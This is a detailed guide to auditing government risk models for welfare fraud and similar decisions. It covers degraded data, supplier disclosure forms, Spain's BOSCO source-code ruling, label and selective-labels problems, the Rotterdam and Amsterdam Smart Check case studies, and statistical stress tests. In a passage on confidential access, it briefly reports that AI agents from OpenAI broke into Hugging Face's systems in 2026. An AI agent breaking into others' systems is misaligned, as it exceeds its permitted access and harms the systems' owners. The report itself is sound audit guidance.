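Case records are often incomplete, or the agency alters them to protect people's privacy. Zaccour and colleagues simulated how this affects an audit, using models trained on two public American datasets. One dataset covered 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within three years. The other covered 221,702 low-income residents of New York, and the task was to predict who had public health insurance. A simulated auditor then received the 30% of cases that the developers had not used and had to estimate whether the model treated racial groups differently.

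With complete records, her estimates fell within a certain range. The researchers then made the records worse in several ways and counted how many estimates still fell within that range.

Even a small amount of missing data made the estimates less reliable. When the researchers deleted 1% of the values of the five most important characteristics, only in the disadvantaged group, an average of 72% of the estimates stayed within the range. Disadvantaged groups tend to have more missing data in real files too, so an auditor should compare the share of blanks in each group before calculating anything else. Sample size also matters. With fewer than 1,000 cases, the results sometimes showed the wrong group as disadvantaged.

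An agency may also leave out whole characteristics to protect privacy, which is a problem if the auditor has to run the incomplete records through the model. For the parole model, the estimates became unreliable after five to seven of the less important characteristics were removed, and for the insurance model after only two or three. If an important one was missing, the auditor could overlook a large disparity. The auditor can avoid this problem by asking the agency to include the model's original predictions with the records, because removing characteristics then does not affect the comparison between groups.

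Synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble the real ones statistically, did worst. Whenever the real data contained a disparity, the synthetic data led the auditor to underestimate it. Data from one of the four generators, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal whether the true disparity was small or large. An auditor can use synthetic records to check that her software works before the real ones arrive, but she should not base a finding about discrimination on them.

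Tables of counts, like the one for the invented benefits agency but split by group, worked much better. The researchers protected these tables with differential privacy, which adds random noise to each count to hide whether a particular person is in the data. A setting called ε (epsilon) controls the noise. In this experiment, the noise changed each count by 1/ε on average, or about 2 people at ε = 0.5 and about 20 at ε = 0.05. An ε of around 0.5 was enough for reliable estimates with 1,000 people, and samples of more than 5,000 allowed stronger protection.

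Such tables can support a serious finding. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had no other data when it investigated the tax administration's algorithm for childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis was used in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. But the agency decides which groups and outcomes the tables cover. An auditor who suspects that the label is wrong, or that the model disadvantages a group nobody thought of, needs the individual records.

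When an agency refuses access to both the model and its predictions, an auditor can try to build a copy of the model. She needs case records and must know the type of model and the settings its developers used. If the settings are wrong, she may report a defect that exists only in her copy. Building a copy worked in the simulation, but for the parole model the auditor needed about 160% more records to get reliable results, because she had to use most of them to train the copy. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net similarly built a replica of the family allowance fund's fraud model and tested it on invented typical cases.

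Auditors should not treat the exact percentages from these simulations as thresholds. The researchers created the large disparities by assigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged group. They also assumed that the auditor knew the true outcome for everyone in her data. In a benefits agency, she would know it only for people who had been investigated, so a real audit is probably harder than the simulated one.

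Privacy law need not prevent any of this. The GDPR's principle of data minimisation restricts an agency to the personal data that a purpose requires, and the simulations help an auditor show which data her audit requires. She can have names replaced by codes, work on the agency's own computers and take away only tables.

### What suppliers tell public buyers

Many public bodies buy their models, and the supplier may hold the code, the weights and the test results. If the agency never received this material, it cannot give it to auditors. The Dutch auditors ran into this problem with outsourced algorithms. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of open records requests to 42 American agencies, which found that the agencies consistently lacked basic information about their own systems, such as what data the developers had used for training.

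One response is to have suppliers fill in a standard form. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has a "FactSheet" with 23 open questions about a system's design, data, performance and oversight. More than 300 public organisations use it. Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who supply, fill in or read them.

Public buyers wanted the forms to help them assess risks and compare products. Suppliers often saw the forms as marketing material or as an obligation that carried little risk. As a result, the answers often lacked the detail about design and testing that buyers needed to make a decision. Suppliers gained little by writing more and had reasons to be vague, including fear of legal liability, competition and uncertainty about how readers would interpret their answers. The coalition mainly checked whether forms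 were complete, not whether they were accurate.

The study is small, and the suppliers interviewed sold products such as knowledge assistants and tools for evaluating proposals, not fraud models. But a company selling a fraud model would probably have at least as much reason to be discreet. The forms are voluntary and often public, so a supplier might well tell an auditor more in confidence.

Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a useful start to a conversation between buyer and supplier, which others should follow up with tests or an independent evaluation. An auditor can therefore use a completed form to decide what to ask for, but it is weak evidence that a model works. If a supplier writes that it "regularly tests for bias", she should ask for the latest test, the data used and the results for each group.

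The best time to secure access is before the agency signs its contract with the supplier. A supreme audit institution usually has a legal right to an agency's records, but that right may not extend to files that only the supplier holds. The contract can require the supplier to keep every version of the code and weights, give auditors access to them, and run the auditors' test cases. These duties should continue after the contract ends, since someone may challenge a decision years later. If an existing contract lacks these terms, the auditor can report the omission as a finding about the agency, even if she learns nothing about the model.

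### Secrecy and the source code of BOSCO

Agencies also withhold information they do have. According to Zaccour and colleagues, the Dutch government refused to allow a technical audit of its fraud-detection system SyRI. The UK government stopped using a biased immigration algorithm in 2020 after a judicial review, but never released further information about it.

In Spain, such a refusal reached the highest court. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025) concerns BOSCO, a program that electricity companies use to check whether applicants qualify for the *bono social*, a subsidy for vulnerable consumers. Civio (2025), the foundation that brought the case, first asked for the source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two lower courts upheld the refusal.

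The government relied mainly on intellectual property and security. An IT official argued that an attacker who could study the code might find a flaw the ministry did not know about. The attacker could then reach data on applicants' incomes, disabilities or experience of gender-based violence, and perhaps the databases of the tax and social security authorities. One of the lower courts added that the program was merely a tool, and that judges could still review whether each decision was lawful.

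In September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo ruled in favour of disclosure. According to Civio, the court found that the government had not explained how releasing the code would harm its intellectual property, which deserves less protection when a public body owns the program and does not sell it. The court accepted that disclosure can create security risks, but it considered these largely foreseeable, so developers can design for them. It noted that outside scrutiny may also reveal flaws. It also pointed out that an error in the program could deny the subsidy to thousands of people, whereas an official's mistake on one form affects one applicant. This is a good answer to the argument that judges can review individual decisions, because someone who receives an unexplained refusal may never suspect that the program is at fault.

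Civio writes that the ruling now applies to any algorithm used by public administrations that affects citizens. That seems too broad, since Civio also reports that the court wants judges to weigh the specific risks in each case. A judge might decide differently about a program that selects tax returns for inspection than about one that checks fixed conditions for a subsidy.

The ruling would also be less useful for a model that rests on correlations. BOSCO applies conditions set by law, so a reader can compare the code with the legal text. At the hearing, Civio said it would settle for the part of the code that makes the decision, to check that it contained the legal criteria. In a risk model, that part might be only "select if the score is above 0.6". The auditor would also need the weights, and the training data to judge where the weights came from. Civio could argue that releasing BOSCO's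 code did not require access to applicants' personal data, but that argument would not apply to a file of past fraud investigations, which contains personal data.

Agencies that look for fraud also have a reason for secrecy because applicants might game the system. If people learn that a model raises the risk score for a missing bank statement, fraudulent applicants will send one in. Zaccour and colleagues mention this as an argument companies use against disclosure, and it has some force for public bodies too. It is strongest for characteristics that are easy to change and merely correlate with fraud, since applicants can then lower their scores and still commit fraud. It is weak for age or past convictions. An agency can also limit the damage by checking some people at random, which applicants cannot learn to avoid.

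The risk of gaming is a reason not to publish the weights, but it has little bearing on whether an auditor may see them in confidence. Zaccour and colleagues point out that the financial sector faces similar risks from transparency but still has standardised audits. An auditor can examine the weights on a secure computer and publish her conclusions without disclosing the weights.

Confidential access can still come with terms that weaken an audit. Goyal and colleagues report that after AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. A public auditor should reject such terms if the law allows it, and otherwise state them in her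 report. At a minimum, she needs to be free to follow up on what she finds and to decide what to publish once the agency has identified what is genuinely confidential.

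## Checking what the model was trained to predict

A risk model predicts its label, the recorded outcome, which may differ from the outcome the agency cares about. The label "error found" covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. The label "rearrested" misses offenders the police never catch and includes some people who were arrested but had not reoffended. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, a model can predict arrests accurately and still predict crime poorly. Once an auditor has the case records, she should therefore examine the label before she calculates a hit rate or an AUC, since both are calculated as if the label were correct.

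In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a well-known study of an algorithm that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. The algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted health costs. Less money went to Black patients than to equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. Zaccour and colleagues cite the study as one that used calibration to demonstrate racial bias. Among patients with the same score, the Black patients were sicker. An auditor who compared the scores only with later costs could have missed the bias, because the algorithm had learned to predict costs.

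### Tracing the label to its source

The auditor first finds the form or decision that created the label. For Rotterdam's welfare model, the labeling rule appears in Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft final report by the team that built the first versions. The program marked a past case as unlawful if the field for a recovered amount was not empty, or if the field for consequences showed that the city had ended or adjusted the benefit. The team considered using deliberate fraud as the label but rejected this because the available data could not always show intent.

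The label therefore records what the city did after an investigation. The team defined unlawfulness as receiving more than one is entitled to, but the rule counted any adjustment. By reading the files of perhaps 100 positive cases drawn at random, an auditor can check whether the label also counted people whose benefit went up, and what happened to it if a recipient successfully appealed against a recovery. She should also check that the agency uses the same definition throughout. When Rotterdam later tested the model in practice, it counted a "hit" only if the city ended a benefit or recovered money. An adjustment alone was enough for the training label but not for a hit, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

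An auditor next checks when the agency recorded the other data. Rotterdam's first data came from an extract made in 2016 about investigations from 2015, so some fields already contained what the investigators had found. One early model showed that benefits were far more often unlawful if the recipient's place of residence was "Suriname" or "Breda". People who live outside Rotterdam have no right to a Rotterdam benefit, and the investigators had most likely corrected the address after finding out. The pattern was real but useless for prediction, because the field would have read "Rotterdam" before the investigation. The team noticed the problem and rebuilt the data as they stood before each investigation. An auditor can test for it by comparing the date of each entry with the date the investigation began.

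An auditor could also easily overlook how the team rebuilt the data for people whom the city had investigated several times. The team used each person's situation just before the first investigation that found something unlawful, so a person with two clean checks and one finding entered the data as a finding. If every check has a 20% chance of finding something, someone checked once has a 20% chance of a positive label, but someone checked three times has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³). A model trained on such data can learn that frequently checked people are risky when they have only had more chances to be caught.

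Some labels record staff judgments rather than findings. Amsterdam trained a model to recognise welfare applications that were "investigation worthy". Lighthouse Reports explains that the model was meant to replicate the first screening by staff, and that the city admitted its labelling was open to subjective interpretation. Such a model learns which applications made caseworkers suspicious, even when the suspicion was unfounded.

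An auditor can measure how subjective a label is by asking two experienced investigators to judge the same files separately. Suppose each of them calls 50 out of 100 applications worth investigating, and they agree on 70. That sounds reasonable, but two people tossing coins would agree on about 50. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

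Agreement among the investigators is only 40% of the way from chance to perfect. No model can predict a label this inconsistent very well, and a high score would mostly show that the model reproduces the judgments of particular caseworkers.

The auditor then compares the label with the legal concept that the agency uses to justify the model. Rotterdam called its project "benefit fraud analytics", and the management summary promised a better and faster view of fraud cases. But the label does not record intent. At most, the city can claim that the model finds people whose benefit the city would stop, change or reclaim after a check. If 40% of the selected people have a positive label, the auditor should not let the agency report that 40% committed fraud.

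An agency that bought its model may not know what label it was trained to predict. Kuehnert and colleagues cite the argument that AI systems bought by governments effectively "make policy". For example, a supplier that labels every repayment as fraud has made a decision that belongs to the legislature or the city council. If the agency cannot explain the label, the auditor can report this as a finding before testing anything else.

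### When only some cases have an outcome

Even a carefully defined label exists only for people whom someone has checked. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and it can mislead a model.

Two districts, North and South, each have 10,000 benefit recipients, 5% of whom have an error in their payment. The agency investigates 20% of recipients in North and 5% in South. If it picks them at random and investigators spot every error, it finds 100 errors among 2,000 people in North and 25 among 500 in South. What a model learns from these results depends on how the agency prepares the data.

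| Data used for training | Error rate in North | Error rate in South | Assumption needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone, with unchecked people coded as "no error" | 1% (100 of 10,000) | 0.25% (25 of 10,000) | Unchecked people have no errors or, for a fair comparison, the agency checks the same share of each district |
| Only checked people, chosen at random | 5% (100 of 2,000) | 5% (25 of 500) | Within each district, the chance of a check does not depend on whether there is an error |
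| Only checked people, with those in South chosen after tips | 5% (100 of 2,000) | 20% (100 of 500) | The data include whatever made the agency suspicious |

In the first version, the model learns that errors are four times as common in North, although the districts are identical. In the second, it correctly learns that there is no difference. In the third, tips are assumed to be fairly good, so that one in five of the people checked in South has an error, and the model learns that errors are four times as common in South. Leaving out unchecked people thus solves the problem only if the agency did not choose whom to check on suspicion, or if the model can take the reason for the suspicion into account.

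The general condition for using only checked cases is:

P(error | x, checked) = P(error | x)

Here x stands for the characteristics in the data. Among people with the same characteristics, those the agency checked must be as likely to have an error as those it did not check. Random selection guarantees this. Selection on suspicion can also meet this condition if x includes everything the suspicion was based on, but x rarely includes a neighbour's phone call or a caseworker's hunch. All three versions also assume that investigators are equally good at finding errors in both districts. If home visits are routine in North and rare in South, even random selection will give distorted results.

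When the agency has recorded each person's chance of being selected, the auditor can correct for unequal checking. People in North had a 1 in 5 chance of being checked, so each error found there stands for 5 errors in the district. In South the chance was 1 in 20, so each error stands for 20. The estimated totals are 100 × 5 = 500 errors in North and 25 × 20 = 500 in South, which are both correct. The method fails if some people had no chance of being checked, because there are no cases from that group to multiply.

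Unequal checking can also sustain itself. Suppose the agency divides next year's 2,500 checks in proportion to the errors it found, 100 to 25. North gets 2,000 checks and South gets 500, as before, and investigators again find about 100 errors and 25, which appear to justify the split. The result is worse if the agency sends all its investigators to the district with the most recorded errors. They then find 125 errors in North and none in South, because they checked nobody there. If the agency checks more people of one origin than another, it can create a difference in recorded errors between protected groups in the same way.

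### What Rotterdam's training data contained

Rotterdam avoided the first mistake by training its model only on people it had investigated, but it had rarely chosen them at random. According to Gemeente Rotterdam, nearly all the investigations in the early training data followed a signal, such as a tip from a resident or a report of declared income. The label was positive for 61% of the people investigated in 2015 and 49% of those investigated between 2007 and 2015. Earlier random samples had put the rate among all recipients between 10% and 25%.

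The project team compared the people who had been investigated with all recipients and found that the two groups differed on a few dozen variables by enough to affect the model strongly. The team warned that the hit rates from this phase did not show how well the model would work in practice, and proposed a trial.

In 2017, the city investigated 151 people drawn at random from the thousand with the highest scores, and 101 drawn at random from all recipients. Investigators received the two groups mixed together, without being told who was in which. This was sensible because an investigator who knows that the model has flagged someone may look harder and so create the label it predicted.

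The city ended a benefit or recovered money in 40% of the high-score cases and 31% of the random ones. The team concluded that the model worked, but the difference in overall hit rate is too weak to support that. If the model were useless, chance would still produce a difference at least this large about one time in eight (p = 0.13). The evidence was better for ended benefits alone, which occurred in 22.5% of the high-score cases and 8.9% of the random ones.

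But an ended benefit may not mean anything was wrong. Of the 700 people the team listed for the trial, 242 dropped out before the investigations began, often because their benefit had already stopped or the city had suspended it. People with high scores had left for work or study more often than people in the random group (8% against 3%). The team suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting who would find a job as well as who received too much. One possible explanation is that the label counted any ended benefit, whatever the reason. If the team was right, the city would be sending fraud investigators to people about to leave welfare anyway.

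Everyone in the high-score group had also been investigated before, compared with 41% of all recipients. This pattern is what one would expect if past investigations were leading to new ones, but it does not prove that the model relied on them, and the team rightly warned that such figures only describe the group. An auditor should therefore check how much weight the model gives to a person's history of investigations.

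Later versions were open to this kind of feedback. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it retrained the model every year, using data on people selected by the model, by theme and at random. Each model's selections therefore helped shape the next model. The selection also left too few young people in the training data. People under 27 made up almost 7% of welfare recipients, so a representative training set would have contained about 880 of them, but the one Lighthouse Reports analysed had 52. Yet age was the most important variable in the model, and young people received higher scores. With so few examples, the model may have learned a pattern that was little more than coincidence.

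The journalists could not check this because the city withheld the labels for privacy reasons. They could show that the model gave young people and women higher scores, but not whether investigators found more violations among them. They also did not know which people the city had selected at random. An auditor should therefore ask, for every case in the training data, for the outcome and the reason the agency opened the investigation.

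### How the city changed its approach

In February 2021, the city's own audit department advised on the model, and the local audit office published its report in April. Both wanted the city to show more clearly how it prevented bias. The city completed the last investigations based on the model later that year. WIRED, which worked with Lighthouse Reports on its investigation, connects the pause to the external auditors' findings. By contrast, *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, says that Rotterdam discontinued the algorithm in 2023 after the journalists' investigation. The earlier date is more plausible because Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage*, dated January 2023, before the journalists published, describes the city as already selecting recipients at random.

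Van Schie and colleagues also argue that the city could have identified the biases before it used the model, by examining the categories in the data and their history in the Dutch welfare system. An auditor can do this with little effort and without access to case records. It could well have raised doubts about a label that lumps forgetfulness together with deceit. However, the auditor needs data on outcomes to measure how large a distortion is.

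The city planned to introduce a new model in 2023 and to train it only on people it had invited at random during the previous five years, to keep out bias from earlier selection methods. This addresses the bias in the training data itself. The city also kept the rule that investigators do not know how a case was selected.

But Gemeente Rotterdam also argued that a model trained on random cases is "by definition" more effective than random selection, which does not follow. Training on random cases removes one source of bias, but if the recorded characteristics are unrelated to errors, even a model trained on perfect data will do no better than random selection. At an error rate of 21%, 1,000 random checks also produce only about 210 positive labels, fewer than the 315 variables in the old model, and a program can easily find accidental patterns in so few examples. The city did intend to measure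 the new model's results after using it, which would provide the evidence its claim needs.

After the local audit office published its follow-up report, *Kleur bekennen*, in 2024, Gemeente Rotterdam's *Afdoeningsvoorstel toezegging wethouder Struijvenberg over Rapport Rekenkamer Rotterdam kleur bekennen* (2024) proposed a guided session in which a council committee would choose and rank the values for the city's algorithms. The choice of label would be a good subject for such a session, because councillors don't need to know any statistics to judge whether a forgotten form should count the same as a hidden income.

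### The cost of a random sample

A random sample gives the auditor an error rate that does not depend on past suspicions. The number of cases she needs follows from a standard formula:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the expected error rate, d is the margin she accepts on either side, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, n is about 1,800. That is a lot for a city like Rotterdam, where the model selected about 1,000 people a year. Comparing North and South with the same precision for each would take about 3,600 checks, and halving the margin would quadruple the number of checks needed.

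A less precise answer is often enough, and estimating a rate of 21% within three points takes about 700 cases. Rotterdam had once checked a random sample of similar size, 771 people, and 24% of the checks led to an ended benefit or a recovery. In the 2017 trial, the figure for the 101 random cases was 31%, but with a margin of about nine points, so the two results are compatible. The team's other possible explanation for the difference was that investigators had started making different choices. If so, the label itself had changed, and an auditor could discover this only by reading the files, not by drawing a bigger sample.

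The main objection to a random sample is that most people in it have done nothing wrong. Gemeente Rotterdam acknowledged that a re-examination weighs quite heavily on a recipient, and saw an advantage in risk models because they mainly select people whom there is good reason to re-examine. At an error rate of 5%, about 1,710 of the 1,800 people in the sample would go through a check that doesn't benefit them, and some of them might get a home visit.

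This is a serious burden, but it should be compared with that of the checks the agency would otherwise carry out. If the invented benefits agency from the start, whose model has a hit rate of 15%, used the same 1,800 checks on high-scoring recipients, it would still check 1,530 innocent people. Random selection therefore burdens 180 more innocent people and finds 180 fewer errors. In return, the agency can find out whether the people it keeps investigating are the ones with the most errors. Random selection also gives everyone the same chance of being checked, whereas a biased model can send investigators to the same people year after year.

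An agency can make the checks lighter, for example by looking only at records it already has. In Amsterdam, experts re-examined applications that the first model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. But a light check finds fewer errors than a full investigation. If the agency uses light checks for its random sample and full ones for high-scoring people, the model will look better than it is, because part of the difference in hit rates will come from checking the high-scoring people more thoroughly. Both groups should get the same check, or the agency should fully investigate a random part of each group to estimate how much the light check misses.

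A city can also spread the sample over several years. If it carries out 1,000 checks a year, it could reserve 150 of them for people chosen at random. With an error rate of 21%, one year's sample would give an estimate accurate to within about 6.5 percentage points. After five years, the 750 cases would narrow that margin to about three points, provided that neither the rules nor the recipients' circumstances had changed much in the meantime.

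## Testing whether the correlations hold in live use

Developers judge a model on past cases, but an agency needs it to work on people whose outcome nobody knows yet. Good results in development can disappear in live use for three common reasons. The model may use information that is not available when the agency decides (leakage), it may rely on something that only happens to accompany the outcome (a shortcut), or the people or the rules may change (distribution shift).

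### Why good results disappear

Rotterdam's corrected addresses were a case of leakage because they revealed what investigators had found. Leakage is harder to see when developers calculate a variable from the outcomes themselves. Suppose an agency adds a variable for the share of past checks in each neighbourhood that found an error. If one of three checks in a neighbourhood found an error, the share is 33%. The person with the error is counted in that share, so the variable contains part of the answer the model is supposed to predict. If the neighbourhood had only one check, the variable contains the whole answer. The share doesn't include a new applicant's own outcome, so the model does worse from its first day in use.

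A shortcut uses information that is available in time, but whose link with the outcome comes from how the agency made its files. In an invented example, a special team in one office handles the most serious cases, and a clerk there types phone numbers without spaces. Files with unspaced numbers contain errors far more often than others, and the program that fits the model will use any pattern that brings the scores closer to the labels. The pattern disappears when the agency introduces an online form that formats every number the same way.

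Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases the agency uses it on. The population may change, for example when a recession brings in many self-employed applicants, who are rare in the training data. A policy change can also cause it. Suppose recipients had to report every gift, and irregular bank deposits predicted errors. If the legislature then allows gifts of up to €1,200 a year, many of the same deposits become legal. The applicants' ages and incomes are the same as last year's, so an auditor who compares only those would miss the change.

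### Stress tests and what counts as failure

An auditor can test for these problems with case records and, for some tests, permission to refit the model. She should write down beforehand what would count as failure, or the agency can explain away any disappointing result. The case outcomes used in the tests should come from random checks where possible, as with any label.

The most informative test is to run the model on cases from later years and other offices. Developers often set aside a random part of their cases for testing, but those come from the same years and offices as the rest, so a shortcut the model has learned works there too. The auditor can fit the model to cases from 2021 to 2023 and test it on cases from 2024. Suppose the agency claims a hit rate of 15%, random checks find errors in 5% of cases, and 32 of the model's 400 selections from 2024 contain errors. The hit rate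 is then 8%, with a margin of about 2.7 percentage points. That is only just better than random selection and well below the claimed 15%.

For the offices, she leaves out one at a time, refits the model on the others and tests it on the one she left out. If it does no better there than random checks, that office has no evidence for using it, however good the average looks. The "fraudescorekaart", which many Dutch municipalities shared, was an obvious candidate for such a test. Lighthouse Reports found that in some of them people with high scores received drastically different treatment from people with low ones. A score that worked in one municipality could have been worthless in the next. (The same question arises for OxRec, whose developers used data on Swedish prisoners.)

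If the model passes, the auditor removes suspect variables and refits it. Blanking out a field isn't enough, because a model trained with that field may behave oddly without it. A fall in AUC from 0.92 to 0.64 after she drops a single field is a strong sign of leakage, and counts as failure unless the agency can show that the field already had its value when the decision was made. A small fall doesn't show that the variable is sound, since other variables may carry the same information, as rent can partly do for neighbourhood. But it does raise the question of why the agency collects the variable at all.

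She can also add a variable that cannot matter, such as a random number, and see how heavily the refitted model relies on it. A real variable that contributes less than the random number has no demonstrated value, and if most of the real variables contribute less, the model has failed. One random number may do well by luck, so she should repeat this with perhaps a hundred. Programs that build decision trees also tend to favour variables with many different values, such as a random number, so a fairer comparison is a copy of a real variable with its values shuffled among the people in the file. She can also try the last digit of the case number. If it predicts errors, the agency has probably numbered its files in a way that reveals how it selected them.

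An auditor can test the developers' whole procedure by randomly shuffling the outcomes across all the cases and then repeating every step, including the choice of variables. Shuffling leaves nothing to predict, so the average AUC on the test cases should be close to 0.5. If it is clearly higher over many repetitions, the procedure lets test outcomes leak into the training, as the neighbourhood averages would. The test cannot detect leakage from a corrected address, because shuffling also breaks the link between the address and the outcome.

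The same exercise shows how good a useless model can look by luck. With 200 test cases, 40 of which contain an error, the standard deviation of the AUC under pure chance is:

√[(40 + 160 + 1) / (12 × 40 × 160)] ≈ 0.05

With so few cases, a model with no predictive power would have an AUC between about 0.40 and 0.60 in 95% of trials. An agency that reports an AUC of 0.58 on such a small sample has therefore not shown that its model predicts anything.

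Comparing a complex model with one that uses only a few variables takes little work and often shows that the complex model is hardly more accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, was about as accurate as a formula based only on age and number of previous convictions. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Matthew Salganik and colleagues had 160 teams predict outcomes such as eviction and school grades from thousands of variables about families. The best entries did only slightly better than a simple model with four variables.

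The complex model fails this test if its advantage on later cases is within the margin of error. For example, if the complex model and a simple formula each select 2,000 cases and have hit rates of 15% and 14%, the one-point difference is within the margin of about two points. The complex model's predictions may still be useful, but the agency could get practically the same result from a formula that an official can check by hand.

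The last test continues for as long as the agency uses the model. Each month, the auditor adds up the scores of the people checked and compares the total with the number of errors found. If 170 people have an average score of 0.30, the model predicts 51 errors, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 39 and 63. A count of 30 is a warning, but about one month in twenty will fall outside the range by chance, so a sensible rule is to say the model has failed the test after two months in a row above the range or two in a row below it. Because investigations take time, the auditor should group cases by the month the model scored them, not the month they closed.

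Agencies may not have kept the figures this requires, especially for separate groups. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 public software projects on GitHub that showed some concern for responsible AI, and found that developers did not log the relevant measures, including those for fairness. These were not government systems, but one would expect projects with that concern to have better than average logging habits.

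### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam thoroughly tested Smart Check, its model for finding "investigation worthy" welfare applications, before using it, but the results did not hold in live use. Caseworkers originally did this screening, and more than half of the investigations that followed found no evidence of wrongdoing, according to a city official's figures in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the screening, aiming to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

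The developers used about 3,400 past investigations and 15 variables, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. They left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a method that essentially draws a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results, so people can see how assets, for example, raise or lower a score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry records that the city also carried out impact assessments on data protection and human rights, and relied on the Netherlands Court of Audit's framework.

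A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected anyway. At its urging, the city reduced the number of variables and dropped age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It considered the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The first serious test was the experts' re-examination of flagged applications, which dated from April 2021 to March 2022. The city's measure of fairness was the false positive share:

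false positive share = applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags / all applicants in that group

Lighthouse Reports put this share at 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch people. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers the same way, which agencies rarely do, and found roughly the opposite pattern, with caseworkers more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

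To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. Suppose the files contain 1,000 Western applicants, 400 of them labelled "investigation worthy", and 1,000 non-Western applicants, 600 of them labelled the same way. Each of the 400 then counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 600 as about 0.83, which makes 500 in both groups. For the remaining applicants, the two weights are swapped. This removes the association between nationality and the label from the training data, so the model is less likely to learn to use variables that stand in for nationality.

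The repair worked in the city's tests. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of false positives, and internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers. But the gap between parents and others, which the city had not examined, grew. The digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart, who advised the city informally, warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee equal treatment of, for example, migrant women. The city also seems to have judged the repair largely on the applications that had revealed the bias, so it had little evidence that the repair would work on new ones.

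The live pilot ran in 2023, from April to August according to Çapkurt's *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (2025), although other accounts give shorter periods. The city told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 (26%). A staff member then used a six-question checklist to decide whether a flagged application needed an investigator.

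The city had wanted fewer investigations, but the pilot led to more. In the training data, more than half the cases carried the label "investigation worthy", whereas the old process had flagged only around 7% of people. As in Rotterdam, the scores were therefore likely to be too high. If the two populations differed only in this respect, a score can be corrected through its odds:

true odds = odds from the score × (0.07 / 0.93) / (0.50 / 0.50)

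A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27. Multiplying by 0.075 gives odds of about 0.096, so the city may have been flagging people who had only about a 9% chance of deserving it. For an even chance, it would have needed a threshold of about 0.93. This calculation is rough because the 7% reflects caseworkers' flags, which may be wrong, but Lighthouse Reports also concluded that the threshold was too low. The city could have found this out before the pilot by checking calibration on a random sample of applications.

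The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and a higher threshold might not have fixed it. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports considered this harder to explain than the excess of flags. Chance may account for some of the bias. If half the applicants were women and half the 408 flags were wrong, about 14.2% of women and 11.6% of men would have been wrongly flagged. With so few applicants, a model that was equally likely to wrongly flag women and men would produce a gap at least that large about 13% of the time. The city would have needed about 5,400 applications for an 80% chance of detecting such a gap.

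Accounts of the model's effectiveness conflict. Çapkurt reports from the city's own evaluation that Smart Check selected applications more effectively than the manual process. Lighthouse Reports found that the likelihood of a flagged application being worth investigating had barely changed. Both could be true if the city counted the number of such applications found, which rises as more people are flagged. The sources also disagree on whether caseworkers screened the same applications in parallel. Pulitzer Center's account describes a human reviewing each one, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model had fully replaced the old process, which left no parallel results for comparison. An auditor would have to settle this first, because without parallel screening the model could only be compared with an earlier period, which is a much weaker test.

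In late November 2023, the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, but the register gives September 2023 as the algorithm's end date.) The city could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt rightly objects that nobody can, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to minimise it. Members of the team had asked for about twelve more months of testing, which at the pilot's pace would have brought the total to roughly the 5,400 applications needed. But the extra applicants would have faced real investigations because of a model that had just missed both its goals, so stopping was defensible too.

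The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers, whose own bias it had measured but not corrected. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists equal treatment and effectiveness as advantages of the model. These claims date from before the pilot, so an auditor who relied on the entry would be misled.

### Equally accurate models that select different people

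When Amsterdam reran parts of its analysis for the journalists, it could not reproduce its original split between training and test data. A different split would have produced a somewhat different model, perhaps just as accurate but with other people above the threshold. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where similarly accurate models make different predictions about the same people.

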